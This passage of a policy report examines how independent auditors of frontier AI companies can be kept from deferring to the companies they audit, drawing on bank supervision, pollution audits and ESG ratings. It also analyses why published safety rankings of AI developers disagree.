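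Bank supervisors have much more power than factory auditors, but they can become deferential too. David Beim, a finance professor, told the Senate that William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, had commissioned him in 2009 to study systemic risk (Beim, 2014). Beim wrote the report with Christopher McCurdy of the New York Fed. They reported that a number of people thought supervisors deferred too much to banks and were therefore less forceful in finding problems and following them up. One supervisor said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in," referring to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), senior officers asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused.

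The report collected opinions after a crisis, when people were looking for causes, and it did not count how often supervisors backed down. It is still useful because payment and access are weak explanations for the deference it describes. Banks couldn't choose their supervisors or lawfully keep records from them, although they elected some of the New York Fed's directors. The report also called the Fed's culture too risk-averse to respond quickly to new challenges, so some supervisors may have been deferring to their bosses rather than to the banks. Five years later, the New York Fed faced the complaint at a U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 113-570*) that it was back to business as usual.

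### Payment by the audited company

In the factory study, audits found 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer did, twice the effect of a returning auditor. The best evidence on payment comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where high-polluting plants had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, and left it unchanged for the rest.

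| | Usual system | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who rechecked the readings | Nobody, as a rule | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of them unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
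| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit. Some may not have measured it at all, since their fees were less than the roughly 40,000 rupees that an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully when the plant had not chosen or paid it. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

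The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues think these plants cut pollution because they expected the regulator to see more accurate reports, and the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The researchers introduced all the changes together, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A reputation for leniency still brings auditors work if they aren't assigned at random, a plant can bribe its assigned auditor if there are no rechecks, and the auditor can't afford to take the measurements if the fee is too low.

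Gujarat's usual system barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of a firm that filed false reports. Auditors misreported despite these rules. Limiting how long a firm can audit a plant does little if the next firm also needs to please the plant.

Some findings in AI audits are harder to recheck than pollution readings. An engineering college could return to a plant about ten days later and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment. A second auditor of an AI company can rerun a hacking test in much the same way, but can't so easily recheck a judgement that the company's managers listen to their staff.

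### Needing the company's goodwill

An auditor who takes no money from a company may still need its permission to see its next model. If the auditor finds a fault in October and hopes to examine an unreleased model in January, they have a reason to call the fault "notable" rather than "serious", even if the company never threatens to withhold access.

The closest evidence comes from stock analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy and used to get private briefings from company managers. Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, found that analysts who issued more favourable recommendations then improved their forecasts more, relative to other analysts, than those who issued less favourable ones. Managers seem to have given friendly analysts better information. The pattern no longer appeared after a US rule, adopted in 2000, restricted companies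 from sharing important information with selected analysts. This suggests that a general rule on access can protect critics better than relying on their individual courage.

METR takes no payment for its assessments, but OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others have given it model access and free tokens (the units in which companies charge for use). It uses these for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a company that withdrew them would disrupt more than one audit. METR lists 15 reports on individual models or groups of models, from March 2023 to September 2026. All 12 on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were partnerships with the developer. The other three had no company involvement and covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download.

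None of this shows that METR has softened a finding, and its criticism of Anthropic's staff survey suggests that it is willing to displease a company. But the UK institute's loss of early access to new models in September shows that this kind of dependence is real. An auditor could reduce it by signing a multi-year contract that lists the models and records it will see, and by paying for the tokens it uses in its own research. A law requiring access would reduce it further, because the company could no longer punish an unwelcome report by ending the relationship.

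### One question at many banks

Bank supervisors use a method similar to a comparative audit, called a horizontal review, in which one team examines the same question at many banks. The team might ask each bank how it would survive a severe recession, request the same documents from all of them, and compare the answers. Team members spend less time with any one bank's managers than a resident supervisor does, and when a manager says a practice is standard in the industry, they can check whether other banks do the same.

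One of these reviews, by the Federal Reserve in 2006, found serious weaknesses in how large banks tested their ability to withstand losses. None of the banks combined all its major financial risks in one test, and none tested a scenario that would make it insolvent (US Government Accountability Office, 2009, *Review of Regulators' Oversight of Risk Management Systems at a Limited Number of Large, Complex Financial Institutions*). Comparing the banks only with each other would not have exposed a gap they all shared, but the reviewers also had an idea of what a good test should include.

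The Government Accountability Office found no case in which weaknesses in risk management had led a regulator to push a bank aggressively to understand its risks better. Regulators said they had held back because the banks were financially strong and had promised to improve. In 2009 a horizontal review team recommended a full examination of the investment office at JPMorgan Chase, according to a 2014 report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general. The New York Fed never carried out the examination, and in 2012 the office lost more than $6 billion. The inspector general couldn't say whether an examination would have prevented the loss.

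In 2009, US regulators carried out a horizontal review of the 19 largest bank holding companies, applying the same recession scenarios to each. They concluded that ten of the companies needed a total of about $75 billion more capital, and required them to get it. Regulators used the comparison to find the shortfalls, but the banks acted because the regulators had legal authority over them. No AI auditor has such authority, so an AI company could respond to a critical comparison by promising to improve, as the banks did before the crisis.

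### Rotation and the knowledge it loses

Regularly replacing auditors is the obvious way to keep them from becoming too familiar with the companies they audit, and Short and colleagues recommend it for factory inspectors. But the auditing firms they interviewed rarely worried about sending the same people back, and several said it saved time because the auditors already knew the site and its staff. The firms' clients could influence who was on the team, but very few tried.

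New auditors have to learn what their predecessors knew. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) compared companies that had published fraudulent accounts with similar companies that had not. Fraud was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's work for a company, and the study found no sign that it became more likely when the auditor stayed for a long time. This gives little support to the idea that new auditors notice more, though it doesn't prove that they missed the frauds through ignorance, since a dishonest company may change auditors on purpose.

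In the United States, the partner who leads a public company's audit must step down from that role after five years, even if the audit firm stays. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) found no decline in audit quality over the five years and little evidence that a new partner improved it. Audit hours rose after a change of partner, as one would expect if the new partner had to learn about the client.

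The New York Fed reorganised its supervision of large banks in 2011, and the inspector general found that turnover on the JPMorgan team had caused a significant loss of knowledge about the bank's investment office. Supervisors had noted risks there years earlier, but hardly anyone who remembered them was still on the team.

An auditor of AI companies could replace a third of each team every year, so that newcomers work beside people who know the company. Departing members should leave a list of unresolved doubts as well as their findings, because final reports tend to omit suspicions that nobody could prove. Rotating staff this way costs less than replacing the whole auditing organisation, but it doesn't help if the organisation itself depends on the company, as Gujarat's three-year limit showed.

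### House style

Auditors also influence how alike companies look. *Auditor Style and Financial Statement Comparability* (Francis, Pinnuck and Watanabe, 2014) compared pairs of US companies in the same industry and year. Reported earnings were more alike when the same Big Four accounting firm had audited both companies than when two different Big Four firms had. The researchers attribute this to each accounting firm's "style", its internal rules for applying the same accounting standards.

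For a comparative audit of AI companies, a shared style helps readers compare companies that have the same auditor but can mislead them about the rest. Suppose two auditors score five companies out of 100 by the same written criteria:

| Company | Auditor 1 | Auditor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | |
| B | 64 | |
| C | 58 | 68 |
| D | | 70 |
| E | | 72 |

Auditor 2 gave Company C ten points more than Auditor 1 did. If Auditor 2 is equally generous to everyone, D and E would have got 60 and 62 from Auditor 1, which would put B at the top. If only Auditor 1 had examined C, readers would think that D and E were clearly the safest. One shared company isn't enough to show that the difference is always ten points, so both auditors should examine two or three of the same companies.

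Using one auditor for all five companies would prevent unequal scoring, but nobody would notice if that auditor was too generous to everyone. It would also put every company's secrets in one place.

### Assignment, pooled fees and rechecks

Assigning auditors centrally stops companies from shopping for a lenient one. A public body could keep a list of qualified auditors, remove anyone with a conflict of interest, and draw one at random for each company. Companies could not reject an auditor who lacks the right expertise, so the body would have to judge competence well. The body could also come under political pressure or grow too close to the industry.

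Pooled payment means that an auditor's income doesn't depend on any one company's approval. Each company pays into a fund, perhaps in proportion to its spending on computing, and the fund pays auditors a fee set in advance. If the companies control the fund, they can still underfund all the auditors. A fee that is too low encourages auditors to skip work, as in Gujarat, while one that is too high wastes money that could pay for rechecks.

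The Gujarat recheck rate would need to change for AI audits. If six companies each had one audit a year, repeating 20% of the audits would mean about one recheck a year, and most auditors would never be rechecked. Rechecking 20% of the findings within every audit would be better. A second team could rerun some of the model tests, reread a sample of the decision records and interview a few of the same staff. This would require companies to admit more outsiders and auditors to keep records good enough for others to repeat their work.

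Hiring two full auditors for every company would give readers two opinions, but it would be expensive. Denmark required two auditors for listed companies until 2005. *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2017) found that companies with joint audits paid higher fees, without clear evidence that the audits were better. Each auditor may also assume that the other has checked a difficult point. For AI companies, a second auditor is probably most useful on the one or two judgements that would change a release decision, if both auditors write down their conclusions before comparing them.

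### Supervising the auditors

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit public companies. Some foreign governments used to keep its inspectors out. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) uses this difference to compare foreign auditors who could face an inspection with those who could not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. They also allowed less manipulation of earnings.

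Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that companies use standard terms of engagement, and that people wait before moving between AI companies and auditors in either direction. But if the supervisor penalises unusual methods, all auditors may adopt the same style and miss the same things. A supervisor can also be too deferential itself, as the New York Fed was.

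### AI auditors in December 2026

The White House Accord resembles Gujarat's usual system more than the experiment. Each of the six companies hires its own auditor, and the commitments Stan lists include no central fund, random assignment or rechecks. Desai, whose firm sells AI assessments, points out that the Accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, such as when a firm assesses safety controls it helped design. The cybersecurity experience of Desai's firm may not qualify it to judge dangerous AI abilities, but the Accord does lack these rules.

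The companies could close part of this gap without a new law by agreeing on one set of terms, publishing what they pay their auditors, and letting a body outside the industry match auditors to companies. Each company has little reason to volunteer for a stricter auditor than its competitors have, so the White House would probably have to ask all six at once.

People in the field also know each other well. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. This timing resolves the concern about that investigation but not about future work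 on OpenAI, which someone without such a tie could lead. An Anthropic employee recently moved to METR. People who make such moves know where to look but may bring the company's assumptions with them.

A waiting period would reduce these ties but make a shortage of auditors worse. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the right skills for a demanding audit system. Skills also go out of date quickly, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* An auditor who spends two years away from the field may therefore be more independent but much less able to evaluate current systems.

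New laws could sharply increase demand for audits. Illinois passed a law in July that requires them, though only to check whether companies keep their own promises. A bill in Massachusetts would require annual compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. If it covered the six companies in the Accord, they would need 18 risk evaluations a year. METR's examination of AI research at Anthropic took about 11 weeks. At that pace, 18 evaluations would take 198 weeks, which would keep almost four full teams working all year without a break. Two members of Congress told Irwin that their planned bill would have the government do some of the auditing while independent organisations grow.

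Requiring two complete audits of every company would nearly double the need for staff, when few people are available. Random assignment does little if only one team is qualified. Disclosing ties, setting fees in advance and rechecking selected findings are more practical because they need far fewer people, and they could begin with the first audits under the Accord.

### What an internal audit department can do

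An internal audit department belongs to the company but reports directly to its board. It checks whether the company manages its risks effectively, and it should have unrestricted access to records and staff. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that such departments are standard in listed companies and banks. SaferAI's scores suggest that they are much rarer at AI developers.

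Such a department could do the frequent checks that outsiders lack time for. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual external audit could miss two or three releases. Internal auditors could test after every release whether the safety filter still covers every route to the model. They could also examine models that only staff use, and keep the knowledge that an outside team loses through rotation. External auditors could then repeat only a sample of these checks.

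If the safety team that each company is forming under the Accord also runs the safeguards, an internal audit department should check the team's work and report its findings to the board, so that the team isn't assessing itself.

Gomez and colleagues discuss keeping the department in-house, outsourcing it, or having an internal chief auditor work with outside specialists. The mixed arrangement seems the most practical for AI companies, since the chief auditor can let only employees see the most sensitive records and bring in specialists when rare expertise is needed. An outsourced department may be more independent of managers, but it increases the security risk and still works for the company.

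No version of internal audit can replace a comparative audit. Internal auditors can't see whether a rival has a better safeguard, and they may share their colleagues' assumptions about what is normal. The public usually doesn't see their reports. Their protection also depends on whether the board will back them against the chief executive, a particular worry in companies still led by their founders. An external auditor can test that protection by asking what happened the last time the internal auditors objected to a release.

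## Why scores and rankings of AI companies disagree

An auditor who has examined several companies has hundreds of findings, but most readers want one grade or a ranked list. Producing either requires deciding which findings count, how to score them, how much weight each gets, and what to do when a company hasn't answered. The three main public ratings of AI companies make these decisions differently. All three put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, but they disagree about much of the rest.

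### From evidence to a grade

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. The institute hopes that making companies' practices comparable will put "reputational pressure" on them to meet higher standards. The summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five companies returned. The staff sorted the evidence into grading sheets for a panel of seven outside experts on AI research and governance. Each expert graded the companies in the domains closest to their own field, using a written scale of absolute standards. The institute converted the letter grades into numbers (A is 4.0, B 3.0, C 2.0, D 1.0 and F 0, with about 0.3 added for a plus or subtracted for a minus). It averaged the experts' grades in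 each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
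| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

No company did better than a C+ overall. The lowest grades were for existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Reviewers also found that no company had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm.

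Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. This lets reviewers give more weight to a serious problem. xAI failed on current harms after reports that its chatbot had mass-produced sexual images of children. A formula might have let its benchmark results offset those reports. But this discretion also means that two reviewers who agree on every fact can give different grades. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that everyone chose C or that the panel was split between B and D.

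Some indicators also measure cooperation with the institute or agreement with its views. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether the company returned the survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 call, organised by the institute, to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could test carefully and still reject that policy.

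### Silence and bad practice

The most serious limit the institute acknowledges is that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. The institute also has to assume that official reports are truthful.

The five companies that returned the survey also have the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may raise a company's grade by filling gaps that reviewers would otherwise hold against it. Both are probably true to some extent, and the published grades can't show how much each contributes.

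The rule for missing answers can decide a ranking by itself. Suppose an auditor asks two companies about the same ten practices. Company A answers every question and follows five of the practices. Company B answers only six questions and follows four of those practices.

| Rule for missing answers | Company A | Company B | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50% | 40% | A |
| Leave them out | 50% | 67% | B |
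| Show the possible range | 50% | 40–80% | Unknown |

Counting unanswered questions as failures penalises secrecy, but it gives companies a reason to answer. If the auditor excludes them, a company can raise its score by refusing to answer the awkward ones. Only the range of possible scores accurately summarises what the auditor knows, and in this case it doesn't support a ranking.

Chinese companies publish few voluntary commitments, which are common in the United States, but they face binding rules that American companies don't. For example, providers of generative AI in China must file details of their algorithms and carry out security assessments before release, and penalties can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. But no binding national rule in China explicitly covers risk assessment for frontier AI. Because of these differences, the institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese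 law for each domain.

Reviewers decided for themselves how much credit to give for practices required by law. The institute then wrote that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. Counting legal duties makes sense for someone choosing a product, because those duties protect users whatever the company's motives, but not for someone who wants to know how the company would behave without them. An auditor can serve both readers by scoring legal duties and voluntary practices separately.

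### What a gap of 0.01 is worth

Z.ai, with a score of 0.88, ranks just above Alibaba Cloud, with 0.87, even though Alibaba Cloud's letter grades are equal or better in every domain. The two companies have the same grade in five domains, and in governance Alibaba Cloud has a D- and Z.ai an F.

Rounding can explain this. The institute appears to round its averages down to the next letter. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+, although it is much closer to a B- (2.7), and xAI's 0.65 is an F, although it is close to a D- (0.7). An F in a domain can therefore stand for any average from 0 to 0.69. The institute prints only letters for the domains, but these invented decimals fit all of them and produce the published totals:

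| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0.6 (F) | 0.5 (F) |
| Current harms | 1.9 (C-) | 1.8 (C-) |
| Safety frameworks | 0.9 (D-) | 0.8 (D-) |
| Existential safety | 0.3 (F) | 0.3 (F) |
| Governance | 0.4 (F) | 0.7 (D-) |
| Information sharing | 1.2 (D) | 1.1 (D) |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.87 |

In this example, Z.ai leads by 0.1 in each of four domains and trails by 0.3 in governance, but only the governance difference shows up in the letter grades.

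One reviewer could reverse the order of these two companies. If all seven reviewers graded governance and one raised Alibaba Cloud from an F to a D-, which adds 0.7, the domain average would rise by 0.1 and the overall score by about 0.017. That would probably be enough to put Alibaba Cloud ahead. If fewer reviewers graded the domain, one person's change would count for more. An auditor should therefore report the two companies as tied.

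Small differences can also look like trends. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in the winter 2025 edition to a C in the summer edition, but its summer score of 2.28 is only 0.02 short of a C+. The summer report gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

### Changing the weights

Averaging the six domains gives each a sixth of the total. This equal weighting is a choice, even if it looks neutral, because it makes information sharing count as much as harm that has already happened.

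A reader who cares most about current harms might give that domain half the weight and each other domain a tenth. With the letter grades taken at face value, xAI scores 0.7 for risk assessment and 1.0 each for safety frameworks and information sharing, while DeepSeek scores 0.7 each for current harms and information sharing.

| Weights | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Half on current harms | 0.27 | 0.42 |

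DeepSeek would overtake xAI if current harms made up more than about 36% of the total, a little over twice their present share. This reversal is likely but not certain, because the decimals behind the grades are hidden and xAI's F could be just below DeepSeek's D-.

If the institute rounds grades down, Z.ai would certainly overtake Meta when current harms make up half of the total score. Meta has a D- in that domain and Z.ai has a C-. With this weighting, Meta would score below 1.20 and Z.ai above it, whatever the exact scores behind their letter grades. Meta's fourth place therefore depends on how much weight a reader gives to harms that products have already caused.

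### How closely three ratings agree

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures only what companies disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover topics such as the sources of training data, tests for risks and how often a company enforces its rules for users. IBM came first with 95 points, and xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgements. Readers can't check the consistency of the Future of Life Institute's grades in this way because those grades are confidential.

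The table below ranks the companies that appear in both indexes, and adds SaferAI's ranking of written safety frameworks for the five it covered. SaferAI's column comes from its December 2025 study, which predates its July 2026 ratings update.

| Company | AI Safety Index | Transparency index | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Google | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | 3 |
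| Alibaba | 5 | 6 | Not covered |
| xAI | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 4 | Not covered |
| Mistral | 8 | 7 | Not covered |

Spearman's rank correlation expresses the agreement between two rankings as one number, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the opposite order. With n companies, and d the difference between a company's two ranks, the formula is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

For the eight companies in the first two columns, the squared differences in rank add up to 18, so the correlation is 1 − 108/504, or 0.79. Five companies appear in all three ratings. When their ranks in each list run from 1 to 5, the AI Safety Index has a correlation of 0.90 with each of the other two ratings. The transparency index and SaferAI have a correlation of 0.70 with each other.

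These high figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear because they cover only five companies. A random ranking of five would have a 5 in 120 chance of reaching at least 0.90. Much of the agreement also comes from first and last place, since every rating puts Anthropic first and xAI last. Each rating puts OpenAI, Google and Meta in a different order.

The ratings aren't independent either. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain, though its own reviewers do the grading. The institute's 2025 evidence sheets included percentage scores for criteria that appear to be SaferAI's, so reviewers may have seen another organisation's marks before giving their own. The ratings also date from different periods. The transparency index covers the companies' flagship models of May 2025, such as Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3,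 which were old by the time the institute collected its evidence.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have had the same problem for longer with ESG ratings, which score companies' environmental, social and governance conduct. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six rating agencies. They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into a common set of categories, so that they could see where two agencies had assessed the same subject and still disagreed. Berg and colleagues then divided the disagreement into three parts:

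| Source of disagreement | What it means | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Two agencies judge the same subject by different evidence, such as the existence of a code of conduct or the number of incidents | 56% |
| Scope | One agency covers a subject that the other leaves out | 38% |
| Weight | Two agencies disagree about how much a subject matters | 6% |

Rankings can disagree because they cover different subjects. DeepSeek, for example, ranks fourth of eight for transparency but seventh in the AI Safety Index. It lets anyone download its model, and it earned 75% of the transparency points for basic information about the model and 44% for information about computing power, where its share was the third highest among all 13 companies. The AI Safety Index has no indicators on these subjects. It covers matters such as dangerous-capability tests and plans for controlling advanced AI, on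 which reviewers found little from DeepSeek.

Assessments of whistleblowing can disagree because they measure different things. Wan and colleagues give a point for disclosing a policy that protects whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute also grades the policy's quality and looks at what happened to people who spoke out. A company that published an adequate policy and then punished its critics could get the point from Wan and colleagues but poor marks from the Institute.

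The disagreement over Google and Meta is harder to explain. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's narrow lead to its more explicit commitments to risk modeling and to monitoring systems after release, and to Google's greater reliance on discretionary phrases. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers used the same set of indicators for safety frameworks, yet gave Google a C and Meta a C-. Since the scope was nearly the same, the difference must come from how reviewers judged the evidence, how they weighted it, or changes to the frameworks between the two assessments. AI Lab Watch, which also counts practices outside the frameworks, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%.

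The ESG percentages shouldn't be applied directly to AI companies. Scope probably matters more here, because SaferAI deliberately assesses only written frameworks and the transparency index only disclosure. Still, weights are easy to see and argue about, yet they accounted for only 6% of the disagreement between ESG agencies. AI auditors are likely to gain more by first agreeing on what counts as evidence for each subject, though weights will still matter for close pairs such as xAI and DeepSeek.

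Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect, in which an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced its scores on particular subjects. A reviewer impressed by Anthropic's openness might, for instance, score its governance generously. Nobody outside the Future of Life Institute can test for this without the individual grades. An auditor can reduce the effect by giving each subject to a different person, who scores all the companies on it without seeing their scores on other subjects.

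Even careful raters would still disagree somewhat. Berg (2025) points out that ESG ratings, unlike credit ratings, have no single measurable outcome. An investor can check whether borrowers with poor credit ratings default more often. For AI companies, the disasters that matter most haven't happened, so nobody can check which rating predicts them best.

### Relative and absolute grades

A relative grade compares a company with its competitors, and an absolute grade compares it with a fixed standard. Readers need both, because a high rank can make a company look good even when it falls short of the standard. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first of nine companies but received only a C+. The reviewers thought that even the strongest companies were far from safe enough.

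SaferAI's results can look very different depending on whether a company is measured against the standard SaferAI chose or against the best current practice in the industry. Anthropic scores 34% on SaferAI's standard. A company that copied the best current practice on every criterion would score 51%, and Anthropic's score is 67% of that. The 67% shows how well Anthropic does by the standards of an industry that is itself far from SaferAI's standard.

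An absolute score still depends on who sets the standard. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which scored companies against 42 policies, gave Google DeepMind 75% before the company had published a safety framework. SaferAI gave it 20% after it had published one. The scores differ by 55 points because the two organisations asked different questions and expected different things, not because Google DeepMind had become that much less careful.

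Another defect of relative scoring is that the order of two companies can change when a third joins, even if neither of the two has changed. Suppose Company A scores 40 for testing and 40 for governance, while Company B scores 30 and 50. An auditor converts each score into a percentage of the best result in that category, then averages the two percentages. A gets 100% and 80%, an average of 90%. B gets 75% and 100%, an average of 87.5%, so A leads. Then Company C joins with 80 for testing and 20 for governance. A's testing score falls to 50% of the best, and its average falls to 65%. B's testing score falls to 37.5%, but its average falls only to 68.75%, so B is now ahead of A, and C leads both with 70%.

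Companies may also aim for the industry average. The five companies in the transparency index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to seek a high one. The five companies' similarities in size and business could also explain the result.

If the leading companies relax towards the average, the average falls. SaferAI's scores for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI average about 25%. If Anthropic and OpenAI each dropped to 25%, the average would fall to about 21%, and next year's leaders could relax again. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes a similar danger in company policies that judge risk against what rivals do. Standards could collapse suddenly if one company lowered its own and many others followed,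 or they could erode through small increases in risk that go unnoticed. An auditor can at least make the decline visible by publishing an absolute standard and keeping it fixed.

### Whether rankings change what companies do

Somewhat inaccurate rankings would still be worthwhile if they made companies safer. There is evidence from other industries that ratings can improve conduct. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) found that firms with poor environmental ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other firms did. The study measured performance by toxic emissions, so the firms changed their conduct and not just what they said about themselves.

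Restaurant grades are a more doubtful case. Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found the same apparent fall in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had hit the region before the grades began, which made the following years look better. The grades may not have improved health, although the higher inspection scores seemed to confirm that they had.

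Rankings can do harm. Dranove and colleagues (2003) found in *Is More Information Better?* that when New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, hospitals and surgeons became more selective about whom they operated on, and sicker patients had worse results. An AI company could respond similarly by dropping the tests most likely to produce an alarming result.

For AI companies, the best evidence concerns disclosure. The average score in the transparency index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, after its researchers began asking companies to submit reports. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and some set up internal procedures for doing so. In 2025, companies could respond to their draft scores by clarifying or adding to what they had disclosed. The average rose by nearly 10 points before publication, and AI21 Labs' score rose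 by 19. A company can raise its score by disclosing more without making its model any safer.

After the earlier gains in disclosure, the average score fell to about 41 in 2025, although the researchers had also raised their standards and kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some of the decline reflected less disclosure. AI21 Labs no longer disclosed the computing power and energy used in training, which it had done a year earlier. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta released no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4.

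A rising score can also be misleading. MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) reported that Meta's SaferAI rating rose from 14% to 22% in a year. But SaferAI first based its ratings on all of a company's public documents and later only on its safety framework, which may explain part of the increase.

The Emirati company G42 is a possible example of writing to the test. SaferAI helped write G42's safety framework and then ranked it third of twelve, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues disclose this connection. SaferAI's advice may well have improved how G42 manages risk, but G42 would have gained the same points if it had only learned which commitments SaferAI looks for. Readers therefore can't tell from the score whether G42's risk management improved.

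There is little evidence that conduct at AI companies has improved. In the winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute wrote that Z.ai had indicated it was developing a plan for existential risk. By summer, Z.ai's overall grade had fallen from a D to a D-, and it received an F for existential safety. Meta rose from sixth to fourth with a more detailed safety framework. Over the same period, xAI stopped returning the survey, and reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Companies might have retreated further without public grades, but there is no similar group of unrated companies to compare them with.

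Rankings seem better at getting companies to publish information than to accept a costly delay. An auditor can make rankings harder to game by giving the most weight to verified results and by choosing some of the tests or records only after companies have submitted their answers. Keeping a core set of questions the same every year also helps, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a company improved or the method changed.

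### When to publish something other than a ranking

A profile shows a company's results in each domain without adding them up. It suits readers with different needs. A hospital choosing a chatbot may care most about privacy and existing harms, while an insurer that covers catastrophes will look first at security and dangerous-capability tests. A profile should include the range for missing answers and the spread of the reviewers' grades.

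A partial order ranks Company A above Company B only if A does at least as well in every domain and better in at least one. These rankings hold however the domains are weighted, and all other pairs stay undecided. The letter grades in the AI Safety Index settle 31 of the 36 pairs among its nine companies. Anthropic comes first, then OpenAI, then Google DeepMind, and Mistral is last. The five undecided pairs are Meta and Z.ai, Meta and Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and xAI, Alibaba Cloud and xAI, and xAI and DeepSeek.

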